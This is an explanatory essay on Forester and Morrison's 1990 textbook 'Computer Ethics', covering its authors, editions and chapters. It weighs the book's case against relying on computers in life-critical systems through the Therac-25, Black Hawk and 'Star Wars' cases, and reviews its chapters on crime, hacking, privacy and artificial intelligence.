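# Forester and Morrison's "Computer Ethics: Cautionary Tales and Ethical Dilemmas in Computing"

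## The book, its authors and its structure

*Computer Ethics: Cautionary Tales and Ethical Dilemmas in Computing* (1990), by Tom Forester and Perry Morrison, is a textbook on the harm that results when computers fail or people misuse them. It relies mainly on reported incidents of fraud, break-ins, software disasters and lost privacy, retold as cautionary tales. Computer ethics, the study of the moral and policy questions that the design and use of computers raise, was a young subject in 1990 and had few textbooks.

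Forester and Morrison's central claim is that computer systems are by nature unreliable, insecure and unpredictable, and that society must face the consequences. This wording comes from the dust jacket, which Gordon Meyer (1990) copied out in *Summary of "Computer Ethics" (book)* for *Computer Underground Digest*, an electronic newsletter on hackers and the law. Forester and Morrison thought the fault lay deeper than careless programming. In a journal article of June 1990, also published in Portuguese as *A insegurança do computador e a vulnerabilidade social*, they argue that digital computers tend to fail totally and are too complex to test fully.

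This description of the book is based on its contents list, its authors' other writings and early reviews, not its full text.

### The authors

Forester came to computer ethics as a writer on technology and society. The bookseller's page *Books by Tom Forester* lists three earlier titles: *The Information Technology Revolution* (1985), *High-Tech Society* (1987) and *Computers in the Human Context* (1989). He studied at Sussex University and at Balliol College, Oxford, and taught in the School of Computing and Information Technology at Griffith University in Queensland. The publisher's notice for *High-Tech Society* lists him as lecturer and director of the school's Foundation Programme, and he was a senior lecturer there by 1992.

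Forester's 1989 anthology, *Computers in the Human Context*, already covered some of the subjects of *Computer Ethics*. It has 548 pages and 15 chapters, only one of which is about ethics, according to the *Bibliography (Computers, Information and Ethics)*. That chapter contains three articles, on monitoring at work, the ownership of creative work, and computer criminals. A year later, *Computer Ethics* gave each of these subjects a chapter or a good part of one. The publisher's description of the anthology also mentions a more critical mood after the "euphoria" that had greeted the microchip in the 1970s, and Forester shared that mood.

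Forester explained his scepticism about the computer revolution in *Megatrends or Megamistakes?* (1992), an address he gave two years after the ethics book came out. He compared the previous decade's forecasts with what had happened. Analysts had expected at least 250,000 industrial robots in the United States by 1990, but there were only 37,000. The "paperless" office was using more paper than ever. Forester had tried the "electronic cottage" himself, working from home full-time for seven years while bringing up a young family, and he reported meeting most of its problems, which he said included loneliness, family conflict and burnout. He concluded that computers were useful tools but had not transformed society. The forecasters had also missed a set of new troubles, and his list of them nearly matches the contents page of the ethics book: unreliable software, computer crime, software theft,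 hacking, viruses and the invasion of privacy. He thought the industry had both promised too much and overlooked the damage.

Perry Morrison was Lecturer in Computing at the University of New England in New South Wales when the book appeared. He had been writing about computers and catastrophe for some years. The reference list of the June 1990 article includes his 1984 paper "An absence of malice: computers and armageddon", published in the journal *Prometheus*. He later moved to the National University of Singapore, where he lectured in psychology, according to the publisher's text for the book's second edition.

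Both men taught computing students, and the book grew out of that teaching. The jacket text emphasizes the dilemmas these students would face as professionals. James Coleman (1991), in the *Book Reviews* column of *College & Research Libraries*, describes the authors' teaching more broadly, as being about the human and social context of computing. The book also drew on Forester's journalism for the newspaper *The Australian*, which printed his "Programming or chaos: a litany of great and grating software disasters" in April 1989. A second piece, on deaths and injuries from system failures, followed that October. One section of the book is titled "Some great software disasters".

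Despite this Australian background, most of the book's examples come from the United States, as Jim Thomas pointed out in his *Review of Computer Ethics*. Thomas was a sociologist at Northern Illinois University who studied hackers and wrote for the same newsletter as Meyer.

### The editions

Basil Blackwell published the book in Oxford in July 1990, and the MIT Press published it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the same year. The MIT Press edition has 193 pages. Meyer paid $19.95 for the hardcover, and there was also a paperback. Allen & Unwin seems to have been involved in Australia. The byline of a 1991 newspaper article by Forester, which Thomas reproduced in *Reply to Tom Forester Article* (1991), credits the book to "Blackwell / Allen & Unwin".

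The MIT Press released the second edition of Forester and Morrison's *Computer Ethics* on December 16, 1993, with a copyright date of 1994, so catalogues and citations give different years. The second edition has 347 pages, including 25 pages of references. It is about four-fifths longer than the first and has new material for teaching.

### Computer ethics as the authors found it

The name "computer ethics" was about fourteen years old when the book appeared. In 1976 Walter Maner, who was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, noticed that the problems in his course often changed or became harder once computers were involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* credits him with naming the field and producing its first "starter kit" for teachers. People had studied computer abuse before the field had a name. Donn Parker, a security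 researcher at SRI International in California, had been collecting cases since the 1960s, and he wrote about the fraud, theft and sabotage that people with access to computers had committed.

In 1985 two philosophers gave the subject a more theoretical footing. James Moor of Dartmouth College, in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, defined it as the analysis of the nature and social impact of computer technology, together with the making and justifying of policies for its ethical use. He argued that the problems arise because computers give people new powers for which there are no rules, or only poor ones. He called this gap a "policy vacuum". It is often hard to fill because people are also unsure how to think about the thing that needs rules. Moor's example was a computer program, which might be the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally protects, or a process, which patents protect,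 or perhaps an idea that nobody can own. Until lawmakers settle what a program is, they cannot say what protection it should have. Moor's later paper, *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics*, gives the more everyday example of whether a supervisor may read a subordinate's e-mail. E-mail at work resembles both a letter on company paper and a private telephone call, and the two comparisons lead to opposite answers.

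Moor also limited the scope of computer ethics. Stealing an office computer is wrong, but it raises no new question because the ordinary rules about theft cover it. A programmer who instructs a bank's computer to pay the leftover fractions of a cent from interest calculations into his own account is also stealing, but the computer is essential to this theft, and the bank needs a policy for detecting what nobody can see happening.

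Deborah Johnson's *Computer Ethics*, also published in 1985, was the first major textbook in the field. Johnson had been Maner's colleague, but while he thought that computers created wholly new moral problems, she thought that they created new versions of old ones, so teachers could apply ordinary moral norms to them. Her book covered the ownership of software, privacy, the responsibilities of computer professionals, and the distribution of technology and power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it quickly became the main text in English-speaking universities.

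Forester and Morrison covered many of the same topics as Johnson, but they did not take a method for settling them from either philosopher. They were closest to Parker in relying on reported cases. Johnson added hacking to her textbook only in the later editions, the first of which appeared in 1994, while Forester and Morrison gave a whole chapter to hacking and viruses in 1990. They also made it a central point that computers do not work well enough, which a moral philosopher might have left to engineers.

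### Eight chapters and an appendix

The first edition runs in this order:

1. "Introduction: Our Computerized Society" sets out the problems that computers have created for society and the dilemmas they pose for computer professionals and users.
2. "Computer Crime" covers the "high-tech heist", its targets and its culprits, the question of how much crime goes unreported, and ways to improve security.
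3. "Software Theft" deals with the growth of piracy, the law of intellectual property, the bearing of piracy on the industry's progress, and attempts to catch the pirates.
4. "Hacking and Viruses" begins with what hacking is and why people do it, and goes on to worms, Trojan horses, time bombs and viruses, which are all programs that do unwanted things on other people's machines.
5. "Unreliable Computers" opens with a section under the blunt heading "Most information systems are failures", and after the disasters it turns to suppliers' disclaimers, the reasons why complex systems fail, and what computer scientists were doing about it.
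6. "The Invasion of Privacy" takes in database disasters, privacy laws, surveillance, eavesdropping and the use of computers in elections.
7. "AI and Expert Systems" is about the meaning of intelligence, the legal problems of expert systems (programs that give advice in a narrow field by applying rules taken from human specialists), and whether artificial intelligence is a proper goal at all.
8. "Computerizing the Workplace" concerns lost jobs, "de-skilling", stress and monitoring, and the health complaints that office workers linked to screens and keyboards.

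The appendix, "Autonomous Systems: the case of 'Star Wars'", is about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to defend against nuclear missiles with a system that would have depended heavily on computers.

Chapters 2 to 8 each end with "Suggestions for further discussion", which include invented situations for students to argue over. The authors' most distinctive claim is about unreliability, so it is a little surprising that it comes after three chapters on crime, piracy and hacking. Thomas estimated that about a third of the book was on computer crime and the "computer underground".

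### Malfunction and misuse

Forester and Morrison divide the harms into malfunction and misuse. Malfunction is the unintended failure of hardware or software, and misuse is harm that people do with working computers. Thomas and Coleman give this division in almost the same words, so it very probably comes from the book itself. The division matters because the two kinds of harm call for different remedies. Laws and penalties may deter a thief or a hacker, but they do little about an error that nobody knows is in the program. Preventing harm from such errors requires building the system better or not relying on it. In their June 1990 article, Forester and Morrison recommended keeping computers out of life-critical systems, those whose failure can kill people.

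The chapters on crime, software theft and hacking cover misuse, and "Unreliable Computers" covers malfunction. Privacy involves both, since a government that spies on its citizens is misusing its computers, but a mistake in a database can also harm someone. Security involves both too, because an intruder commits the misuse but gets in through a weakness in the system. The workplace chapter fits the division least well. A system that times a clerk's every keystroke may be working perfectly and used exactly as its maker intended, so if it makes the clerk's job worse, neither "misuse" nor "malfunction" quite describes the problem.

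Partly because of this breadth, Thomas wrote that "in some ways, the book is misnamed". He observed that, besides ethics, it deals with the risks of relying too much on computers and with the large social issues of privacy, artificial intelligence and the computerized workplace. He did not mean this as a serious fault, and he called the book "fun and worth reading".

Whether he was right about the title depends on how broadly "computer ethics" is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics* gives a narrow sense, in which professional philosophers apply theories such as utilitarianism to the use of computers. Little in Forester and Morrison's book fits that sense. The book does fit the broad sense, which includes professional standards, law, public policy and even some of the sociology and psychology of computing. Moor's definition allows a more exact comparison. Its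 first half, the analysis of what computers are and how they affect society, describes most of the eight chapters well. Its second half, which concerns policies and the reasons that justify them, fits the book less closely, although Forester and Morrison do argue for a policy of keeping computers out of life-critical systems.

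## Why the authors thought computers should not be trusted with lives

Forester and Morrison argued against relying on computers in the book's fifth chapter, "Unreliable Computers", and more briefly in "Computer unreliability and social vulnerability", their June 1990 article in *Futures*. Other writers had already warned that industrial societies were becoming dependent on technology, but Forester and Morrison traced the problem to the digital computer itself, arguing that it could fail totally and could not be tested completely. They also reviewed the remedies that institutions and computer scientists had proposed and judged none of them adequate yet.

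Forester and Morrison used "social vulnerability" to mean a society's exposure to harm when the computers it depends on fail or are misused. Their references include a Swedish committee's study of the subject from 1978 and 1979, a cable fire in a Tokyo telephone office, and a "stray rodent" that halted the computers of the Nasdaq stock market in December 1987. In *Technological vulnerability* (1996), Brian Martin, who studied technology and society at the University of Wollongong in Australia, uses "risk" for the danger that a technology poses to the public and "vulnerability" for the chance that an outside event will disrupt a whole system. If the system is a society, a computer failure can be the outside event. Engineers can try to make computers fail less often, or people can prepare to manage without them when they fail. Forester and Morrison had little faith that engineers would succeed,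 at least where lives were at stake.

### Total failure and incomplete testing

A worn mechanical part often works a little worse before it stops working, and a small disturbance to a dial usually produces a small error in the reading. Digital machines lack this protection. Nothing in the way they store numbers keeps a small fault from having a large effect. For example, a computer might store a number in 16 binary digits, or bits, each worth twice as much as the one to its right. (The examples in this paragraph are illustrations, not the book's.) A fault that flips the rightmost bit changes the number by 1, but the same fault in the leftmost bit changes it by 32,768, so a setting of 200 becomes 32,968.

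Programs are hard to test thoroughly because they can meet so many different situations. If a program's behaviour depends on 50 independent yes-or-no conditions, those conditions can combine in about 1.1 quadrillion ways. Testing a million combinations every second would take about 36 years, and one more condition would double the time. Real programs also respond to the order and timing of events, which adds many more cases.

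Other things can't be tested under every possible condition either, but testers can usually infer the results they haven't observed. An engineer who has seen a bridge carry ten tons and then twenty can be fairly sure that it will carry fifteen. David Parnas, a software engineer whose papers Forester and Morrison cite, explained in 1985 that this reasoning fails for programs because a small change in the input can send a program down a completely different path. The two premises therefore support each other, since the abrupt changes possible in digital systems make success in one test weak evidence about a similar case that nobody tried.

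### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is the best-documented of the cases. It gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that no authority officially investigated the accidents. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which two computer scientists, Leveson and Turner, pieced together from lawsuits and the papers of American and Canadian regulators.

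The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with an electron beam, or turn the beam into X-rays to reach deeper ones. X-ray treatment required a beam current about 100 times greater, because a filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. On older machines, separate electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented the beam from firing in an unsafe arrangement. On the Therac-25, AECL left much of this work to software.

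In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The program was setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and an error made it stop checking for changes early in that period. The screen showed her correction and the turntable moved to match, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Stoppages were common and had always been harmless, so she pressed the key to proceed. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she did not know that her patient was trying to get off the table. His prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads on a small area, in less than a second. He died five months later. A second man was overdosed at the clinic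 three weeks after the first and died within a month.

The overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments. The patient, who should have received 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, and he died that April from complications of the overdose.

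Both errors fit Forester and Morrison's argument. The counter jumped from its highest value to its lowest in one step, and the editing error appeared only when a practised operator typed fast. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the editing error until the Tyler hospital's physicist explained that the data had to be typed quickly.

Leveson and Turner, however, blamed poor software engineering and the decision to build a machine whose safety relied on software, though they accepted that almost any complex program can misbehave in unexpected ways. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same editing error, which a physicist at the University of Chicago traced after noticing that fuses blew whenever new students used the machine. The students made unusual mistakes at the keyboard, but the Therac-20's independent circuits stopped the beam, so the error was only a nuisance.

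They also documented AECL's poor response to complaints. In February 1986 the company told the Yakima hospital, which had reported an earlier injury, that the Therac-25 could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although the machine had burned a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months before. After the accident of January 1987, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way in which the software might fail. This was close to Forester and Morrison's second premise, but the regulators still allowed computers in radiation therapy, provided that hardware would stop a dangerous beam whatever the program did.

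### The Black Hawk helicopter

The Black Hawk crashes are much weaker evidence. In November 1987 the Knight-Ridder news service reported that investigators blamed radio waves for five US Army UH-60 Black Hawk crashes since 1982 that killed 22 servicemen. RISKS Digest (1987), an electronic forum on the dangers of computers, reposted the story. Signals from radio towers and radar could enter the helicopter's wiring and create false commands, and the hydraulic system and stabilator (the movable rear wing) were especially susceptible. The Army had listed mechanical causes for three of the crashes and had not explained the other two. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ordinary Radio Waves Allegedly Can Knock Down Combat Copter*, Army spokesman Major Phil Soucy said the Army could not link "a single death or a single incident" to the interference.

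The Army's position was hard to follow after that. Within days it decided to shield the controls because radio waves had caused a "complete hydraulic failure" in tests, according to a *Chicago Tribune* story in the following week's RISKS Digest (1987). Four months later, Soucy told UPI (1988) that interference was not a safety hazard and had at worst moved the stabilator four or five degrees in tests. He attributed about 80 percent of Black Hawk crashes to human error. *Army discounts Black Hawk glitch* (Vinch, 1988) reported that by June the official description of the problem was a "correctable nuisance".

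Colonel Charles Quisenberry, who directed an Air Force study of interference in 1988, disagreed. He said that interference had caused Black Hawks to crash and kill their crews, according to The New York Review of Books. Military Periscope's *UH-60 Black Hawk multirole helicopter* records that a contractor received $46.5 million in August 1989 to harden the helicopters. They were clearly vulnerable to interference, but whether it killed the 22 men remains unsettled. Interference leaves no physical trace, and Leach and Alexander's *Electronic Systems Failures and Anomalies Attributed to Electromagnetic Interference* (1995) notes that investigators of aircraft and ship failures have often struggled to identify a cause.

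Even if radio waves caused every one of the crashes, we can learn little about software from them. The suspected fault was in the shielding, and the Navy had already demanded better shielding for its own version, which could fly close to radio towers safely. The case shows that electronic controls can fail suddenly, but not that engineers are unable to find or fix such a fault.

### What the press reports left out

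Forester's 1992 address, *Megatrends or Megamistakes?*, contains errors about both machines. It calls the Black Hawk a US Air Force fly-by-wire aircraft, one in which electronic signals replace the mechanical links between the pilot and the control surfaces. Most of the helicopters belonged to the Army, which had 846 by March 1988, while the Air Force and the Drug Enforcement Administration together had 44. Mechanical linkages and hydraulics carried the pilot's movements to the rotor blades, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Evaluation of Aeronautical Design Standard*. Fletcher (2008) still described fly-by-wire as part of a planned upgrade. The stabilator, which did respond to electrical signals, may have misled Forester.

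The address also calls the Therac-25 an X-ray machine, but it could deliver either X-rays or electrons. Both Tyler patients were there for electron treatment, and they were hurt because the machine mixed the settings for the two.

These slips do not change the fact that people died, but they make each case look like a purer example of computer failure than it was. "Fly-by-wire" suggests that a computer was flying the helicopter, and "X-ray machine" leaves out that the machine switched between treatments, a step the missing interlocks should have guarded. Leveson and Turner complained that earlier accounts of the Therac-25 were "oversimplified, with misleading omissions". Their own account came out three years after the first edition of *Computer Ethics*, for which Forester and Morrison had to work mostly from newspapers, magazines and professional newsletters. Reporters are good at establishing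 that something went wrong but often have little to say about the causes, and the recommendation to keep computers out of life-critical systems depends on those causes.

### Failed business systems

The business cases were about money. According to press figures from the time, Bank of America abandoned a $20 million system for managing trust accounts after spending another $60 million trying to make it work. The insurer Allstate started a project in 1982 with an $8 million budget and a 1987 deadline, later revised to $100 million and 1993. Based on cases like these, the chapter claimed in a heading that most information systems are failures. The second edition softened that heading.

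The two projects are good evidence that large programs are hard to write and that managers are bad at predicting the cost, but poor evidence for total failure. Both went wrong over several years rather than in an instant, while people inside the companies could see the bills. The losses also differ from a patient's death because a bank can write off a bad system and start again.

### "Star Wars"

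Forester and Morrison's appendix applied the argument to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", where failure would have done the most harm. The appendix is titled "Autonomous Systems" because the initiative's computers would have had to detect a nuclear attack, pick out the warheads and direct weapons at them within minutes, leaving people little time to intervene.

Parnas was the best-known critic of the software. He had long experience with military programs, and in 1985 he joined an official panel on the computing that the defence would need. He resigned within weeks and explained why in a series of short essays. He argued that the programmers would not know in advance exactly how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave. The system would run on a network of computers, sensors and weapons, some of which the attack itself might destroy. Nobody could test it under realistic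 conditions before a war, and the war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Large programs normally become dependable because people use them, find errors and fix them, but this one would have to work the first time.

Parnas allowed that such a program might happen to work, but he thought no one could ever have good reason to trust it. Without that trust, the United States could not give up its missiles, and the Soviet Union would have a reason to build more because it could not count on the defence failing.

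Other members of the panel disagreed. In their report of December 1985, they proposed a looser design in which separate parts could operate in battle with little coordination, which they thought would make the software manageable. This design would limit how far a single error could spread, but it would not supply the missing test. "Star Wars" is the best example for Forester and Morrison's recommendation, because no simple device could have backed up the computer as the fuses did on the Therac-20.

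### Redundancy, testing and proof

The claim that digital computers by nature fail totally is too strong, because engineers can design them to fail partially. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each piece of data, so that if one bit flips, the hardware can identify and correct it. This would correct the 32,768 error above before it reached the program. Aircraft makers install several computers so that the controls still work if one fails. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988 with digital fly-by-wire, has five flight-control computers of two different types.

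Redundancy works less well against errors in the program, because identical copies contain identical mistakes. One answer is to have separate teams write separate versions. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea by running a million tests on 27 independently written versions of one program. Different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult, so the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

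The claim about testing has held up better. Regulators commonly ask that catastrophic failures of an aircraft system occur less than once in a billion flying hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine and 34 years on 10,000 machines. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published the general argument in 1993 and concluded that testing could not establish reliability this high. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar view. In *The Risks of Software*, an article for general readers in Scientific American, they suggest that this uncertainty may mean limiting the computer's role where safety depends on software, which is a milder version of what Forester and Morrison recommended.

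The Therac-25 shows how far claims about a system's safety can exceed the evidence. An AECL manager said the software had been through 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. By the same reckoning, even if the software had run that long without failing, this would support only a claim that it fails no more than about once in 900 hours. Yet the company's 1983 safety analysis, which excluded programming errors, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure.

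Mathematical proof can avoid some of these problems because it can cover every possible input at once. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took around 20 person-years. Part of CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine code, also has a proof. When researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with random programs, they found errors in every other compiler they tried but none in the proven part of CompCert.

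In 2025 and 2026, verified software was used mainly in small, critical components such as system kernels, compilers and encryption libraries. Most software still had no proof that it matched its specification. By 2026 AI systems could write long computer-checked proofs, which should make verification less laborious. But a verified program can still cause harm if its specification is wrong. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, the software did what its designers had specified. It pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was about to stall.

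The second premise is largely sound, and the first describes a common design fault that good engineering can reduce. But the two premises don't justify the recommendation without a comparison between the computer and whatever would replace it. People make mistakes too, as suggested by the Army's figure of 80 percent for human error in Black Hawk crashes. Forester and Morrison's case for a complete ban is stronger where a computer is the only safeguard and much weaker where an independent device can stop the machine.

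Later failures support their concern about dependence on computers. In January 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide after contractors accidentally deleted files, causing its system for sending safety notices to pilots to fail. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries. Neither failure was caused by an attack. Keeping the aircraft on the ground was disruptive, but it was the safe response to a failed system. Stopping does not always protect an aircraft already in the air or a patient on a treatment table.

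## Crime, hacking, privacy, artificial intelligence and work

The other subject chapters of *Computer Ethics* are mostly about what people do with computers that work, but the chapter on artificial intelligence questions whether the machines can do what their promoters claim.

### Crime that goes unreported

The contents list that Meyer copied out includes a heading in the crime chapter on whether reported crime is "the tip of an iceberg". There is good reason to think it is, since a clerk who alters a bank's records may leave nothing for anyone to notice, and a bank that notices may keep quiet for fear of alarming its customers.

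Any estimate of the total is weak for the same reasons. It requires dividing the number of known cases by the share that victims report, which nobody knows. A hundred known frauds imply 1,000 in all if victims report one in ten, and 10,000 if they report one in a hundred. The known cases may not be typical either. According to Thomas, studies attributed 60 to 80 percent of computer crime to insiders. That figure could be too low, because an employer can quietly dismiss a dishonest clerk, or too high, because a skilled outsider may escape notice.

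Thomas also cited a 1988 article by Richard Hollinger and Lonn Lanza-Kaduce, who found that the testimony behind American computer crime laws relied heavily on anecdotes and press reports. Forester and Morrison relied on similar material. Although such stories can't show how common each kind of crime is, they can show what kinds are possible. Forester's *Megatrends or Megamistakes?*, delivered in Zurich in November 1991 and printed a year later, describes a case that a count of frauds would miss because nothing was stolen. In Chicago in 1986, a laid-off Encyclopaedia Britannica employee got into the text of the next edition, changed references to Jesus Christ to Allah and inserted the names of company executives in odd places.

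### Copying software

In the same address, Forester argued against copying software on economic grounds. If copying takes away the reward for writing programs, programmers will move to better-paid work and less new software will appear. Developers will also charge paying customers more to cover the losses they expect. He quoted an industry estimate that copying cost American producers $10–12 billion a year. He thought the law could do little, since copying was easy to do and hard to prove, and he put his hope in changing people's attitudes.

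The loss from copying depends on how many copiers would otherwise have paid. If a million people copy a $100 program and one in ten of them would have bought it, the maker loses $10 million, not $100 million. Thomas complained that the chapter skipped this question. He also wanted it to separate people who resell copies from those who swap games or collect programs out of curiosity. Still, he found the chapter generally non-judgmental, and he noted Forester and Morrison's observation that more and more software makers were giving up copy protection because it did not work.

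Forester's price argument is doubtful too, because a free copy competes with the paid one and can hold its price down. The decline he feared also did not happen. Microsoft's annual revenue grew from about $1.2 billion in 1990 to about $23 billion in 2000, while copying remained common. Copying may have slowed the industry's growth, but it did not stop people from writing software.

The dispute over intellectual property is partly about whether rivals may copy a program's method. Under copyright, a rival may still write his own program for the same job. A patent on the method can stop him, which rewards the inventor but may hold up anyone with an improvement. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, had no patent, and Lotus and Microsoft later sold better spreadsheets based on the same idea. James Coleman, in *Book Reviews*, called the chapter's discussion of these positions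 "brief but cogent". The Australian philosopher Weckert, in *Intellectual property rights and computer software*, challenged an assumption of most writers on the subject, arguing that it is far from obvious that unauthorised copying is morally wrong, apart from being illegal.

### Hackers and viruses

The hacking chapter covers people who break into computers and several kinds of harmful program. A virus copies itself into other programs and runs when they run. A Trojan horse looks useful but secretly does something else, and it need not copy itself. A logic bomb does its damage when some condition is met, such as the removal of its author's name from the payroll. If the condition is a date, it is called a time bomb. A single program can combine these. For example, a Trojan horse can release a virus that contains a logic bomb. A worm spreads across a network by itself, without attaching to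 another program. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released the most famous early worm, which infected about 6,000 machines. Coleman praised the chapter for making such distinctions clear to readers without technical training.

Thomas thought the chapter on hackers was the most troublesome in the book. It cited studies suggesting that "severe social inadequacy" was typical of many hackers, but he said its sources did not give an accurate picture of the computer underground. The chapter mostly ignored the reasons hackers themselves gave, such as the challenge, the excitement, and the satisfaction of succeeding and learning more. He also objected to its grouping hackers with virus writers. He wrote that hackers depended on networks that ran smoothly, so they opposed viruses as strongly as the police did.

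Thomas had studied hackers directly, with Meyer, so his first objection deserves some weight. The second is less clear, because people tend to describe their own motives flatteringly, and Thomas admitted that these reasons were too simple to explain hacking. Morris complicates the third, because he wrote a program that spread through other people's machines but, as Godwin (1991) noted in *Re*, by all accounts intended no damage. He used a method like a virus writer's with a motive like an explorer's, so covering both subjects in one chapter seems reasonable if the chapter explains how they differ.

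Thomas credited Forester and Morrison with saying that no simple answer explains why people hack, and with asking whether the law should treat someone who only looks around a system like someone who does harm. The passages he quoted later, in his reply to Forester, show more sympathy for hackers than his review suggests. Forester and Morrison asked whether a democracy might need some gifted and "recalcitrant" people who could find out what official databases contained. They cited the Chaos Computer Club, a group of West German hackers who, they wrote, broke into government computers and told the public more about the Chernobyl nuclear accident than the West German government did. They also called burglary a "poor analogy" for such break-ins, arguing that an intruder breaks nothing, so there is no obvious intent to cause harm. That argument is weak because a burglar who uses a stolen key breaks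 nothing either.

In July 1991 Forester took nearly the opposite position in a column for *The Australian*. He wanted some hackers jailed, called computer break-ins "burglary plain and simple", and said he knew of no case in which revealing the contents of a state database had done good. Thomas replied by quoting the book. Mike Godwin, a lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, pointed out that the law punishes burglary harshly because it threatens people in their homes. He instead compared many intrusions to a neighbour's child climbing the fence at midnight to swim in the pool, which is also illegal but much less serious.

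The column also got facts wrong. Forester wrote that the Legion of Doom, an American hacker group, had disabled the emergency telephone system in nine states. According to Godwin, its members had only copied a memo from a telephone company's computer, and the information in it was publicly available in print. Thomas also disputed Forester's claim that West German hackers had sold American military secrets to the KGB, citing Katie Hafner and John Markoff's book *Cyberpunk*, which reported that the Soviets had received commercial software and some fairly unimportant files. Four months later, Forester repeated the claim in Zurich. Such errors matter more when a writer teaches from cases, because his readers have little other information to judge by.

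Godwin added that people had far more to fear from badly designed software than from hackers. Forester and Morrison's chapter on unreliable computers supports this claim.

### Privacy

The privacy chapter opens with "database disasters", such as the case of Terry Dean Rogan, which was well known in the United States in the 1980s. An escaped prisoner used Rogan's identity, and the Los Angeles police entered a warrant under Rogan's name in the FBI's national crime database. Police elsewhere then arrested Rogan several times for crimes he had not committed. The Los Angeles police could have added the real suspect's physical description to the record but did not, even after learning of the mistake. Even a 1 percent error rate in a database of 20 million records means 200,000 faulty records.

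Surveillance can do harm even when every record is correct. Forester took up the journalist David Burnham's argument about "transactional data", the records people leave when they telephone, pay or travel. Each record may be trivial, but together they reveal a person's friendships, spending and movements. A right to inspect and correct one's file would have helped Rogan, but it would do little for someone who objects to the file's existence, because corrections would only make the surveillance more accurate.

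The chapter has a section called "Big brother is watching you". Its heading in the 1994 edition names the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that the NSA had been collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records, which were transactional data in Burnham's sense, listed the numbers, times and lengths of the calls, but not what people said. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

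The chapter ends with computers in elections, where errors can be hard to detect because the ballot is secret and voters cannot check how the machine counted their votes. In a 1988 report on the problem, Roy Saltman of the US National Bureau of Standards recommended, among other things, that election officials stop using punch cards with pre-scored holes, because the small pieces of card did not always come away cleanly. Officials in Florida still used such cards in the 2000 presidential election, and the dispute over how to count them went to the Supreme Court.

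### Artificial intelligence

The first edition's jacket put "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks, and the chapter on it seems to have been similarly sceptical. Coleman wrote in *Book Reviews* that the more extreme claims for AI, and some of the theory of knowledge behind them, came under "particularly sharp attack".

The chapter discusses early on what intelligence is. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that we judge a machine by whether its written conversation could pass for a person's. The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that good answers do not prove understanding. He argued that a person who knows no Chinese could produce sensible replies by following a rule book for arranging Chinese characters, without understanding any of them. Forester dismissed talk of "thinking" computers on other grounds, saying that the analogy between a conventional computer and the brain had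 "long been discredited". The two certainly work differently, but so do birds and aeroplanes, which both fly, so the difference doesn't show which tasks a computer will be able to do.

James Moor was more cautious. According to *Computer Ethics 1985*, a blog post about the early literature, he thought AI research had not yet shown that computers would match people at most intellectual work. He saw some merit in Hubert Dreyfus's argument that understanding requires grasping the whole context, but he also pointed to expert systems that worked well and left the question open.

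Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, the best-known expert system, in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections. It held several hundred rules taken from specialists. One rule counted certain features under the microscope, together with growth without oxygen, as evidence of strength 0.6 that an organism was *Bacteroides*, a gut bacterium. Another counted the infection's probable starting point as evidence of strength 0.7 for the same conclusion. When both applied, MYCIN added 70 percent of the difference between 0.6 and 1, so the total was 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had written each plan. They approved 65 percent of MYCIN's plans and between 42.5 and 62.5 percent of those by each of five Stanford faculty members.

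Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use. In 1984 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that if a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic. That would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of diarrhoea long before the treatment ended. MYCIN had no rules about that, and no representation of what a patient is. This was a serious objection to the assumption that engineers could capture expertise by writing down enough rules.

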